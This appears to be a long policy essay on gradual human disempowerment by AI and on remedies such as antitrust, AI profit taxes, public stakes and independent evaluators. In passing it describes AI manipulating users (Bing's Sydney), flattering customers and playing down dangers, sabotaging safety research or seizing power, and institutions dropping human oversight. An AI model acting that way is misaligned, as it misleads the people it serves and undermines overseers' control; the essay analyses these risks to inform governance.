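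It also helps to ask whether the company's reason would still hold if it had no competitors. A test result showing that a danger was smaller than expected would still be a reason. The reasons in the table of safety frameworks depend on what rivals do, so they would not hold. They could still be good reasons, since a pause by one company achieves little. But a company that gives up a promise only because its rivals won't match it should support a law that requires them to. Anthropic has asked for such laws, though its leaked draft was weaker than Amodei's later plan.

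A company that drops a promise just as it starts to cost money is more suspicious than one that revises it years before it applies. If a company is honestly learning, it should also sometimes make its rules stricter at its own expense. Anthropic's 2026 record on this is mixed. In February it gave up its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a training run to meet a higher standard than it had at the time. Unlike the promised pause, the delay is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide how long it lasts and what counts as enough progress.

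Outsiders also need a way to check whether an announced pause changes what a developer does. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could answer that question if the company lets them publish what its staff and chips were doing in those six weeks.

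## Could these processes add up to a permanent loss of human influence?

Customers, courts and voters can still restrain an AI company that drifts from its promises. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these restraints work partly because institutions need people, and that AI could end that need. If they are right, people could lose influence over companies, governments and culture at about the same time, and would have no strong institution left to turn to.

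According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Widespread automation alone doesn't meet this standard. If a tax office runs entirely on AI, voters still have control over it as long as they could elect a government that would rehire the clerks.

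### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. Coffee drinkers have money because employers want their work, and they can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want that money.

People keep these systems working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. They are also protected, though not by anyone's design, because a state that starves or terrorises its people loses the workers, taxpayers and soldiers it relies on. Kulveit and colleagues think this second protection may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

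AI would weaken that protection by doing people's work better or more cheaply. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the compute, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people must also follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, and few of these obligations have an equivalent for software. When students and companies expect that a machine may soon have a skill, they have less reason to invest in it, so fewer people learn it and employers need the machine more. Companies that insist on human oversight also lose business to competitors that don't.

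Deliberate controls would weaken next, because many of them, including strikes, rely on the same need for people. A boycott matters less once the boycotters' share of spending has shrunk, and a government can more safely ignore protesters when it doesn't need their taxes or labour. AI would also be better than people at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as selling addictive products.

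These steps require AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including judgement and persuasion, but it need not disobey or plot against anyone. Partial automation could increase human influence for a while, as in Korinek and Suh's model, where it makes the remaining workers more valuable.

### Economy, state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

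Suppose the spending that people control grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 25 years people are twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to 19%, which is relative disempowerment. If the prices of land and energy have kept pace with the economy, people can afford only about a fifth as much of either as they once could, and the disempowerment has become absolute, even if films and software are almost free. The example leaves open who controls the other 81%, and critics of the argument think it would probably be other people.

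| System | Why it serves people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | It needs workers and customers | People are well off but direct little of the spending | Land, energy or food becomes unaffordable |
| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and willing compliance | Services improve, but votes and protests change less | People can neither understand the rules nor resist them |
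| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them | Human art flourishes at the margins | Ideas that harm people spread without them |

Even a dictator needs people to staff the army and police. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken both checks, and perhaps to let governments stop unrest before it starts.

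*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disagrees, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Its reasons are that attackers can hack or misuse the systems, that the systems lack the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that strong states rely on, and that automation leaves more citizens unemployed and angry. The danger of hacking seems real, but it would give ordinary people little protection, because a rival state or an ambitious general would be more likely than protesters to hijack a robot army.

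Kulveit and colleagues apply ideas from evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and one that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep such an idea alive without human believers. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode is good evidence that machines can pass on a cultural pattern, but only weak evidence that people can't stop one, because Sydney did little harm and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

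*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, looks for disempowerment in individual conversations. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a tax form may have lost nothing, but someone whose view of reality or of their own values has become distorted has lost something important. The study links these individual cases to a wider loss of human influence through competition. Work that people produce with AI could displace what people make alone because it is faster to produce, even if it reflects human values less well.

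### Are oil states a preview?

Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison for governments is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also come to care less about its citizens.

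The evidence from oil states is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The oil-rich monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, for instance, existed before oil was found there, though oil money may have helped them survive.

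Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already an industrial democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. The United States and Western European countries would also be rich democracies before any AI windfall, so in this respect they resemble Norway more than Kuwait. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, so Norway is not evidence that democracy can survive when the state doesn't need its people. The autocracies aren't evidence of what such a state would do either, since they all still need human soldiers and police.

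AI may also be a poor substitute for oil as a source of public money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but moves income towards lightly taxed capital, and further automation of public services strains the budget in all but two EU countries. If foreign investors own the new machines, even more of the income escapes tax. Such a government would be short of money and would still have to persuade voters to accept higher taxes or fewer services. The oil comparison therefore applies better to a country that hosts the leading AI companies and taxes them well than to one that buys their services from abroad.

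Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion of Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that taxes matter as much as they suggest. In 2012 the presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained that 47% of Americans paid no federal income tax, and Mowshowitz points out that those people could still vote. He thinks ordinary people have influence mainly because they can refuse to work or rebel, and that AI would take away both threats.

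### When one repair strains another system

A government could tax the winners if the economy stopped serving people, and voters could replace a government that stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing one system this way can shift the burden to another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but people now depend on the government for food and rent, and it no longer needs their taxes. If a later government stopped paying its critics, they would have no wages to fall back on.

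The same can happen with culture. A government strong enough to protect people from AI propaganda could also decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger, but it would also leave policy more exposed to preferences that voters had picked up from AI-made media.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could get around the problem of income by giving everyone capital, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. Nobody would then need a new government payment each year. In the comments, Kulveit objected that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The author asked why this dependence would matter more than it does today. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that workers who lose their savings can earn more, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

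That reply shows that people would have more to lose, but not that a government would be more likely to take it from them. Nearly every voter would own capital under such a plan and so have a reason to defend it. Burden shifting is a good argument against relying on a single repair, but it doesn't show that every repair would fail.

### How slow damage could end in collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that might never cause a visible breakdown, while Kasirzadeh explains how gradual damage could cause one. A disturbance, such as a faulty AI model or corrupted data, spreads through connections between systems, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. Other AI systems amplify it by building on the flawed output, and the effects can loop back and make the original fault worse. Eventually the damage reaches a threshold at which one more small disturbance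 causes a sudden, drastic change.

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Criminals can easily hack household devices, and deepfakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts.

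Society survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Disinformation has left people too divided to cooperate on repairs, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the opposite view, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered, helped by vaccines that scientists in several countries developed. The 2040 scenario shows how separate harms could combine, but not that they are likely to, since every step in it would have to go wrong.

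A toy model shows how the timing works. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 points, loses 6 points a year to new damage and regains 4 through repair. After t years,

resilience = 100 − 2t

so it is 50 after 25 years. Suppose also that the society collapses if its resilience falls below 20. A shock that costs 40 points at the start leaves 60, and the society survives. The same shock after 25 years leaves 10, and the society collapses. The danger begins after year 20, when resilience drops below 60. Nothing dramatic happens that year.

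All of this depends on repair being slower than damage. If the society responds to the damage by regaining 6 points a year instead of 4, the damage doesn't accumulate, and the society is as able to survive the shock after 25 years as it was at the start.

### What if society pushes back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out this kind of response. In his reading, their scenarios contain only feedback that makes the harm worse, and people appear in them as onlookers, although in past technological upheavals people organised, changed laws and sometimes rioted. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who lose their jobs or autonomy to it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, so a loss of influence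 in one place need not become global, and some trends may reverse.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before such AI exists. He compares it with a bank run, in which depositors cause a bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. A prediction about AI could instead prevent the predicted outcome, if enough people believed it and acted.

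The claim that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse, and the 2040 scenario includes protests and riots, although they only add to the chaos. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect AI-equipped police to contain it. Jedlička's criticism is more convincing as a complaint that neither paper measures how strong resistance would be relative to the forces it opposes.

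The toy model shows why relative strength matters. Suppose resilience again loses 6 points a year and repair restores 4, but people notice the damage and repair an extra 0.1 points a year for every point already lost. Resilience now levels off near 80, so the society can always survive the shock. Next, suppose the damage also feeds on itself and adds 0.06 points a year for every point lost. Resilience then sinks towards 50 and drops below 60 after about 40 years, two decades later than in the original model. From then on, the same shock would destroy the society despite the extra repair.

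Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. If damage and repair in the original model both ran five times as fast, the society would be in danger after four years, the length of one US presidential term.

Recent events support Jedlička's view that people will not be passive. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also cites hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, but concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The data-centre votes of November 2026 involved far more people and directly restricted what companies could build. Even so, a town that rejects a data centre can still use models run elsewhere, and its employers can still replace staff with them.

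Some resistance also works because employers need workers, a need that AI would remove. The studios made concessions because they could not produce enough shows without writers. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation. British workers gained much more power later in the century through unions and votes, but the economy needed their labour then.

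The data-centre votes are better evidence against a permanent loss of influence than the writers' strike, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. This is true even though the writers won more detailed protection against AI.

Conflict may not repair anything. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns that survivorship bias can make earlier escapes from technological traps seem reassuring, because the societies that escaped are the ones still here to look back on them.

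### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if powerful AI systems were truthful and did what their users wanted, presidents and chief executives could ask whether they were about to lose control. Only a few governments and companies would lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people would have to agree on a response. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and would have a strong personal interest in keeping their power.

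Commenters on the essay were less hopeful. One asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers when good ones are available. Another pointed out that people can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains. A ruler might also accept a deal that promised a century of wealth and power before AI took over, and anyone who refused could lose out to rivals who accepted.

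The essay describes a scenario that counts against its own objection, with about 20 frontier developers and hundreds of smaller companies that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies stop selling the truthful kind. Those who still warn of a problem sound like political opponents, and most people ignore them. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, this honesty may carry over to other questions, and developers could keep truthful models for their own use.

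An adviser could also weaken a person who keeps the same goals throughout. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures this loss as

loss = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

with both amounts judged by the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, the option of ignoring the adviser becomes less valuable as the adviser's influence grows. Suppose an investor could once have earned $100 alone but, after years of relying on AI, would now earn only $60 without it. If the adviser delivers $80, following its advice is still the best choice, yet the investor is $20 worse off than if they had never started. A truly loyal adviser would presumably deliver more than $100. The model is therefore a warning about advisers whose aims differ somewhat from their users', and does not refute the hope placed in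 loyal ones.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Shareholders would still own the AI companies, and citizens could still vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappeared, all income would go to owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition would push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. One commenter replied that by the same reasoning companies could never grow, since competition is supposed to eliminate their profits too. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference, and AI systems that controlled their own budgets might do the same.

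Kulveit doubts that a legal right to money or office guarantees real power. In the United Kingdom, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, while the person nominally in charge approves decisions made elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome for voters, in which institutions come to treat human judgement as slow and expensive and gradually remove it. People keep their voting rights and formal authority but no longer take part in the real decisions.

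A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, rebels drove out James II, and later British monarchs gave up power after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI of France. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost power to entrepreneurs. Both examples show that rulers and owners can lose control, but the power went to other people who wanted it, so neither shows that everyone can lose control at once.

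For this reason, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the argument is convincing only if AI systems fail to serve people's interests or a small group ends up in charge. It also doubts, as Carl Shulman does in his reply to Christiano, that AI could remain for long obedient enough not to seize power but not good enough to look after people's interests. AI systems that researched the problem honestly would probably make progress on it, and any that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

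Kulveit disagrees. He thinks people could be disempowered even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of. Mowshowitz thinks the original paper should have stated the premise that people will increasingly let AI systems run without direct human control because this is more efficient. A company that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Shareholders can still order a company to wait, but doing so may ruin it.

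That would be a serious loss of influence, but not yet a permanent one. If every competitor had to wait, no single company would be ruined. Governments have imposed costs on whole industries before, for example by banning child labour. They find this much harder when the competitors are in other countries, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing if rival states can't agree on limits.

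### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that people's deliberate controls will fail once institutions no longer need their labour. Many people whose labour the economy doesn't need still have plenty of influence. Retired people do little paid work and receive a large share of public spending, yet few governments dare to cut their pensions. Better evidence supports the premises that companies will replace people when AI is cheaper and that wealth can buy political influence.

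Votes protect retired people, and so do younger workers who love their parents and expect to retire one day. In a fully automated country, people would still have votes, but there would be no workers to protect them. Retired people therefore don't disprove the premise, but they show that economic usefulness isn't the only source of political power.

Evidence against the premise could appear long before full automation. Suppose a government came to draw most of its revenue from AI companies. If voters could still make it raise those companies' taxes, or remove AI from a public service and rehire people at a higher cost, their control would have outlasted the state's need for their taxes. Reversing a use of AI is weak evidence if it costs little. The Pentagon, for example, dropped Claude but switched to other companies' AI rather than returning the work to people.

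Researchers could also track whether public opinion predicts policy less well as wages provide a smaller share of tax revenue. If it still predicted policy well after a large fall in that share, the premise would look doubtful. If the link weakened first in the most automated countries, and lobbying or a general decline in democracy could not explain the pattern, Kulveit and colleagues would have their first direct evidence. They would find it hardest to explain a government that lost an election and left office even though its army and police force were largely automated.

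## Which remedies act on these processes, and what do they cost?

No single law could interrupt all of these processes. Breaking up a monopoly, for instance, does not help workers when companies in a competitive industry replace them with AI. Some remedies also work against each other, and the hardest choice is how many companies should build the most capable AI.

### Keeping markets open

Through merger control, a regulator can act before a company gains power by blocking a purchase that would let it shut out rivals. The US review of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is the main current test of this remedy. But a company that grows by building its own data centres doesn't need merger approval, and Nvidia's deal with Groq suggests that a company can get much of what it wants from a rival without a merger.

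Access rules act on power that a company already has. They require the owner of a bottleneck, such as a large cloud service, to supply rivals on the same terms as its own business. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) calls for more competition among compute providers, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open distribution channels.

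Nobody has measured what such rules would do for AI, but Corrigan cites a result from the telephone industry. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that a significant share of the new patents came from small and medium-sized companies. AT&T had invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared they would undermine its business.

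That result probably overstates how well access rules would work for compute. Any number of companies can use a patent at once, but a chip that is training one developer's model can't train another's, so a regulator would have to decide who gets chips during a shortage. The settlement also barred AT&T from other industries, so newcomers there didn't have to fear it as a competitor. A cloud company required to serve its rivals could also still give them slower service.

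A government can also provide compute itself. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, in a paper quoted by the supercomputing writer Lockwood, uses "public AI" to mean publicly owned cloud services, data and models, along with utility-style regulation. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The main obstacle is scale. A $1 billion cluster would cost about 0.15% of what the five largest US technology companies are forecast to invest in 2026. Such a cluster could help universities check developers' claims, but it wouldn't create a competitor, and much of the money would probably go to Nvidia.

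### Taxing AI profits

Taxes leave the structure of the market alone and redistribute what companies earn. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models when they could pay for a transfer of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. The condition amounts to

Θ · (1 − c) · R ≥ b

Here b is the cost of the payments and R is AI-related capital income, both as shares of GDP. A fraction c of that income is spent on running AI and complying with rules, and the government collects a fraction Θ of the rest. In the model, R grows as AI becomes more productive at the tasks it automates, so the condition sets a minimum for that productivity.

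Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that costs take 60% of the income and that the government collects 14.5% of the rest, roughly the effective rate of US federal corporate tax. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the government collected 33%, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times. Further increases in the rate would lower the threshold by less and less, so Nayebi sees little need for full nationalisation.

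But the 5.6 figure conflicts with simple arithmetic. A government that collects 14.5% of the 40% left after costs gets 5.8% of AI's capital income (R). Even if R made up all of GDP, that couldn't pay for transfers worth 11% of GDP. At the 33% rate the government gets 13.2%, so R would have to reach 83% of GDP, leaving at most 17% for wages and everything else. If cheaper computing cut costs from 60% to 20%, an R of 42% of GDP would be enough at the 33% rate. Governments can also tax wages and sales. But on Nayebi's assumptions, AI profits could fund payments this large only after most income had moved to capital.

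Market concentration makes the payments easier to fund, because companies with market power earn extra profit that the government can tax. The condition becomes

Θ · (1 − c) · (R + H/ε) ≥ b

where H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With four equal firms, H is 0.25. If ε is 1 and the government collects 33%, the R it needs falls from 83% of GDP to 58%.

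Buyers pay for that extra profit through higher prices, and under these assumptions the government recovers only 13 cents of each extra dollar. Users and governments may also become locked in to a few suppliers. Nayebi therefore doesn't recommend concentration. The model doesn't calculate whether people would be better off overall, but it does show that a government that opens AI markets will need to collect a larger share of the smaller profits or find the money elsewhere.

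The main weakness of profit taxes is that companies can record their profits in another country, for example by placing their patents there and charging other branches for using them. A country that only imports AI services has even less to tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI to be a stopgap, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by avoiding it, and countries that give up some of AI's benefits may fall behind those that don't.

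### Owning part of the companies

A government that holds shares in a company owns part of the whole business, wherever it books its profits. Norway's petroleum fund and Singapore's state investors show that governments can collect more this way than their tax rates suggest. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American version for AI on 18 June 2026. His bill would take half the stock of large AI companies and put it in a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office. The fund would pay out 5% a year, which would give each American just over $1,000 if all of it went to direct payments.

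According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company whose annual AI sales reached $200 million. Investors in a growing start-up would lose half their shares when its sales reached that level, which gives the start-up a reason to stay small or sell itself early. The summary also states that companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but the public's payments would fall by half if AI shares lost half their value.

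As of June, no other senator had formally sponsored the bill, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But the general idea has support across party lines. President Trump has also proposed government stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A 5% stake in the companies Sanders wants to tax would pay each American about $100 a year.

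Although it campaigns against monopolies, the Open Markets Institute called government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in its November newsletter, *Public Equity in AI?* (2026). Its objections to similar deals in other industries help explain why. Stienon (2025), in *The Flaws in President Trump's Industrial Strategy*, argued that owning shares gave the government little control over companies. The "golden share" in US Steel let the government veto some decisions but not enforce the new owner's promises to invest. The government also swapped $8.9 billion in grants to Intel for a 10% stake, and Intel indicated that it would use the money to pay debts instead of building factories. Stienon's greatest concern was that Trump made these deals without congressional oversight and could use the shares to reward or punish companies.

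Sanders's bill partly addresses that concern, because seven commissioners would manage the shares and no more than four could come from one party. But the president would still nominate them. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and describes these stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

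Ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. Axios points out that a government with OpenAI shares would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The American Action Forum objects that government stakes make regulators harder to distinguish from market participants. Wilkins and Tucker reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

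The arguments partly concern different questions. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership share AI's gains and which strengthen oversight. The government could fund public dividends from non-voting shares while a regulator that held no shares made safety decisions. That would weaken the conflict of interest, though ministers would still know how much voters would lose if share prices fell. It would also leave people dependent on the government for their payments, which is the burden-shifting problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

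### Protecting regulators from capture

Disclosure rules show who influenced a law. For example, members of the European Parliament who lead work on a bill must list the outsiders who gave them input. Such lists could give researchers some of the evidence they need to prove capture. But companies can route money through newly created corporations, as Leading the Future reportedly did, and disclosure changes little unless voters or rivals act on it.

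Limits on movement between government and industry make connections less valuable. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. Since the lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, clients had apparently been paying for access. The United States already bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years, but they can still advise lobbyists. A broad ban would also make it harder for governments to hire the engineers they need from the AI industry, because many would refuse a public job that closed off their next one. A ban only on lobbying former colleagues would deter fewer engineers, since they could still do technical work.

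The evidence for independent evaluators is better, though it comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluations involve more judgement than pollution readings, but the conflict of interest is the same when developers choose their own evaluators, as they could under Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

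Someone still has to assign the evaluators. Ball warns that one central regulator would be an especially attractive target for special interests, and prefers several competing bodies. The Gujarat experiment suggests this would work badly if the bodies competed for developers' business.

### Keeping governments able to switch

Contract terms can lower the cost of leaving a supplier. In the earlier example, an agency facing switching costs of $12 million could pay $9 million a year for a service that a rival would provide for $5 million. If portable data and shared technical formats cut the switching cost to $3 million, the supplier could charge at most $6 million a year. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch providers, and from January 2027 they may not charge for this help.

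In 2003, American mobile phone customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed networks. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months prices fell by nearly 7% for the heaviest users but only 1% for the lightest. A similar right may help AI customers less, because a phone number works the same way on any network, while instructions written for one model can fail on another.

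The European Commission has also proposed grading cloud providers on four levels of "sovereignty" for public-sector data. American companies would struggle to reach the highest levels, according to Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026). The scheme would protect agencies from pressure by a foreign government, but it could leave them with fewer or worse suppliers, and a European provider could be just as hard to leave.

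None of these remedies helps an agency whose staff can no longer do the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the introduction and 22% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have contributed, but the fall appeared within months. Agencies could preserve skills by having staff do a sample of cases unaided and compare the results with the model's. This costs money every year and helps only when something goes wrong, so it would be easy to cut from a budget.

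### Few developers or many?

An agreement to slow AI development works only if every participant keeps it. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping it, three developers would all do so 73% of the time, but ten would all do so only 35% of the time. A regulator would also have fewer companies to inspect if there were only three. However, each of three equal developers would control a third of the most capable AI, and a government in a dispute with one of them would have only two alternatives.

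The best number of AI developers depends on which harm is the concern. Each additional developer reduces the danger that one company will dictate prices or policy, but adds to the danger of a disaster if one careless developer could cause it alone.

People who want fewer AI developers often propose a joint project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that companies and countries that want to slow down can't do so alone, and that a single global project would let them devote more effort to safety. It concedes that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a US-led project of allied countries that would eventually absorb private developers' largest training runs. In response to the worry that this would concentrate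 power, it argues that power is already heavily concentrated, but it accepts that the project could be more bureaucratic and stifle different approaches.

Corrigan argues that a few companies building nearly identical models would form a "digital monoculture" with the same weaknesses, and would be less likely to pursue the unusual ideas that small firms try. Corrigan also cites research finding that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because thin profits leave little money for research. So even someone who cares only about innovation shouldn't want as many developers as possible.

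*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry between countries pushes governments to centralise AI in the name of security, while mistrust prevents the cooperation that would make everyone safer. Each country could then have one powerful project that still races the others, combining the harms of centralisation with those of competition.

Several proposals try to let AI developers cooperate without weakening competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that governments create specific ways for rival developers to work together on safety while keeping the goals of competition policy. This would be narrower than the broad antitrust exemption the companies requested. It would spread good safety methods but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists profit sharing between companies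 as another option. If the winner of a race would earn $100 billion and the loser nothing, a rule that moved $30 billion from the winner to the loser would cut the difference to $40 billion. But companies that share profits also have less reason to compete on price.

Sanders's fund would have a similar effect. Because it would own half of every large AI company, it would gain little when one took customers from another, and it could use its votes to make all of them slow down. The companies would remain separate, but seven commissioners would have a veto over the whole industry.

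A more promising design is to supervise compute and leave the model market open. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could learn about most large training runs from them, however many developers rented their data centres. It could then apply the same limits to every developer. But the government would come to rely on this concentration of ownership and might hesitate to break it up.

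### Measuring human influence

Governments need to measure human influence to tell whether any of these remedies preserve it. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but researchers can compute only some of them today.

| Indicator | Available today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | Yes, every quarter | A way to separate AI from other causes |
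| AI's share of GDP | Partly | Accounts that separate AI from other capital |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | No | Records of how companies decided |
| Spending by AI without supervision | No | Payment data that identify AI agents |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Partly | Reliable labels or detection |
| Close relationships with AI | Partly, from surveys | The same questions repeated over years |
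| Complexity of laws | Yes, from length and wording | Evidence that AI caused any change |
| Voters' influence on policy | Partly, after long delays | Current data that link opinion to policy |

Some of the missing data would be cheap to collect. Sanders's bill, for instance, would require anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI services to report the purchase to the tax authority. Congress could adopt that rule without the bill's stock tax. Nayebi suggests tracking how much of AI's capital income the public receives, after subtracting any special subsidies to the industry.

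Voters' influence is the most important indicator in the table and the hardest to interpret. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for rich citizens and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. If researchers can't agree on how much influence voters had before AI, they will struggle to show that it has fallen.

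Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, or how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that decides for them. A company could report that managers approve every important decision, even if those managers had not rejected an AI recommendation in years. How often managers overrule the AI would be more informative, but a low rate could also mean that the AI was usually right. Companies could test whether managers are really checking by inserting a few deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many they catch.

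## How should gradual processes change the ranking of AI risks?

Governments, charities and AI companies can't pay for every remedy at once, so they need a way to divide staff and money among the risks. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends multiplying each harm's likelihood by its impact and allocating effort in proportion to the result. By that rule, a 10% chance of losing $50 billion deserves as much effort as a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, because the expected loss is $5 billion either way.

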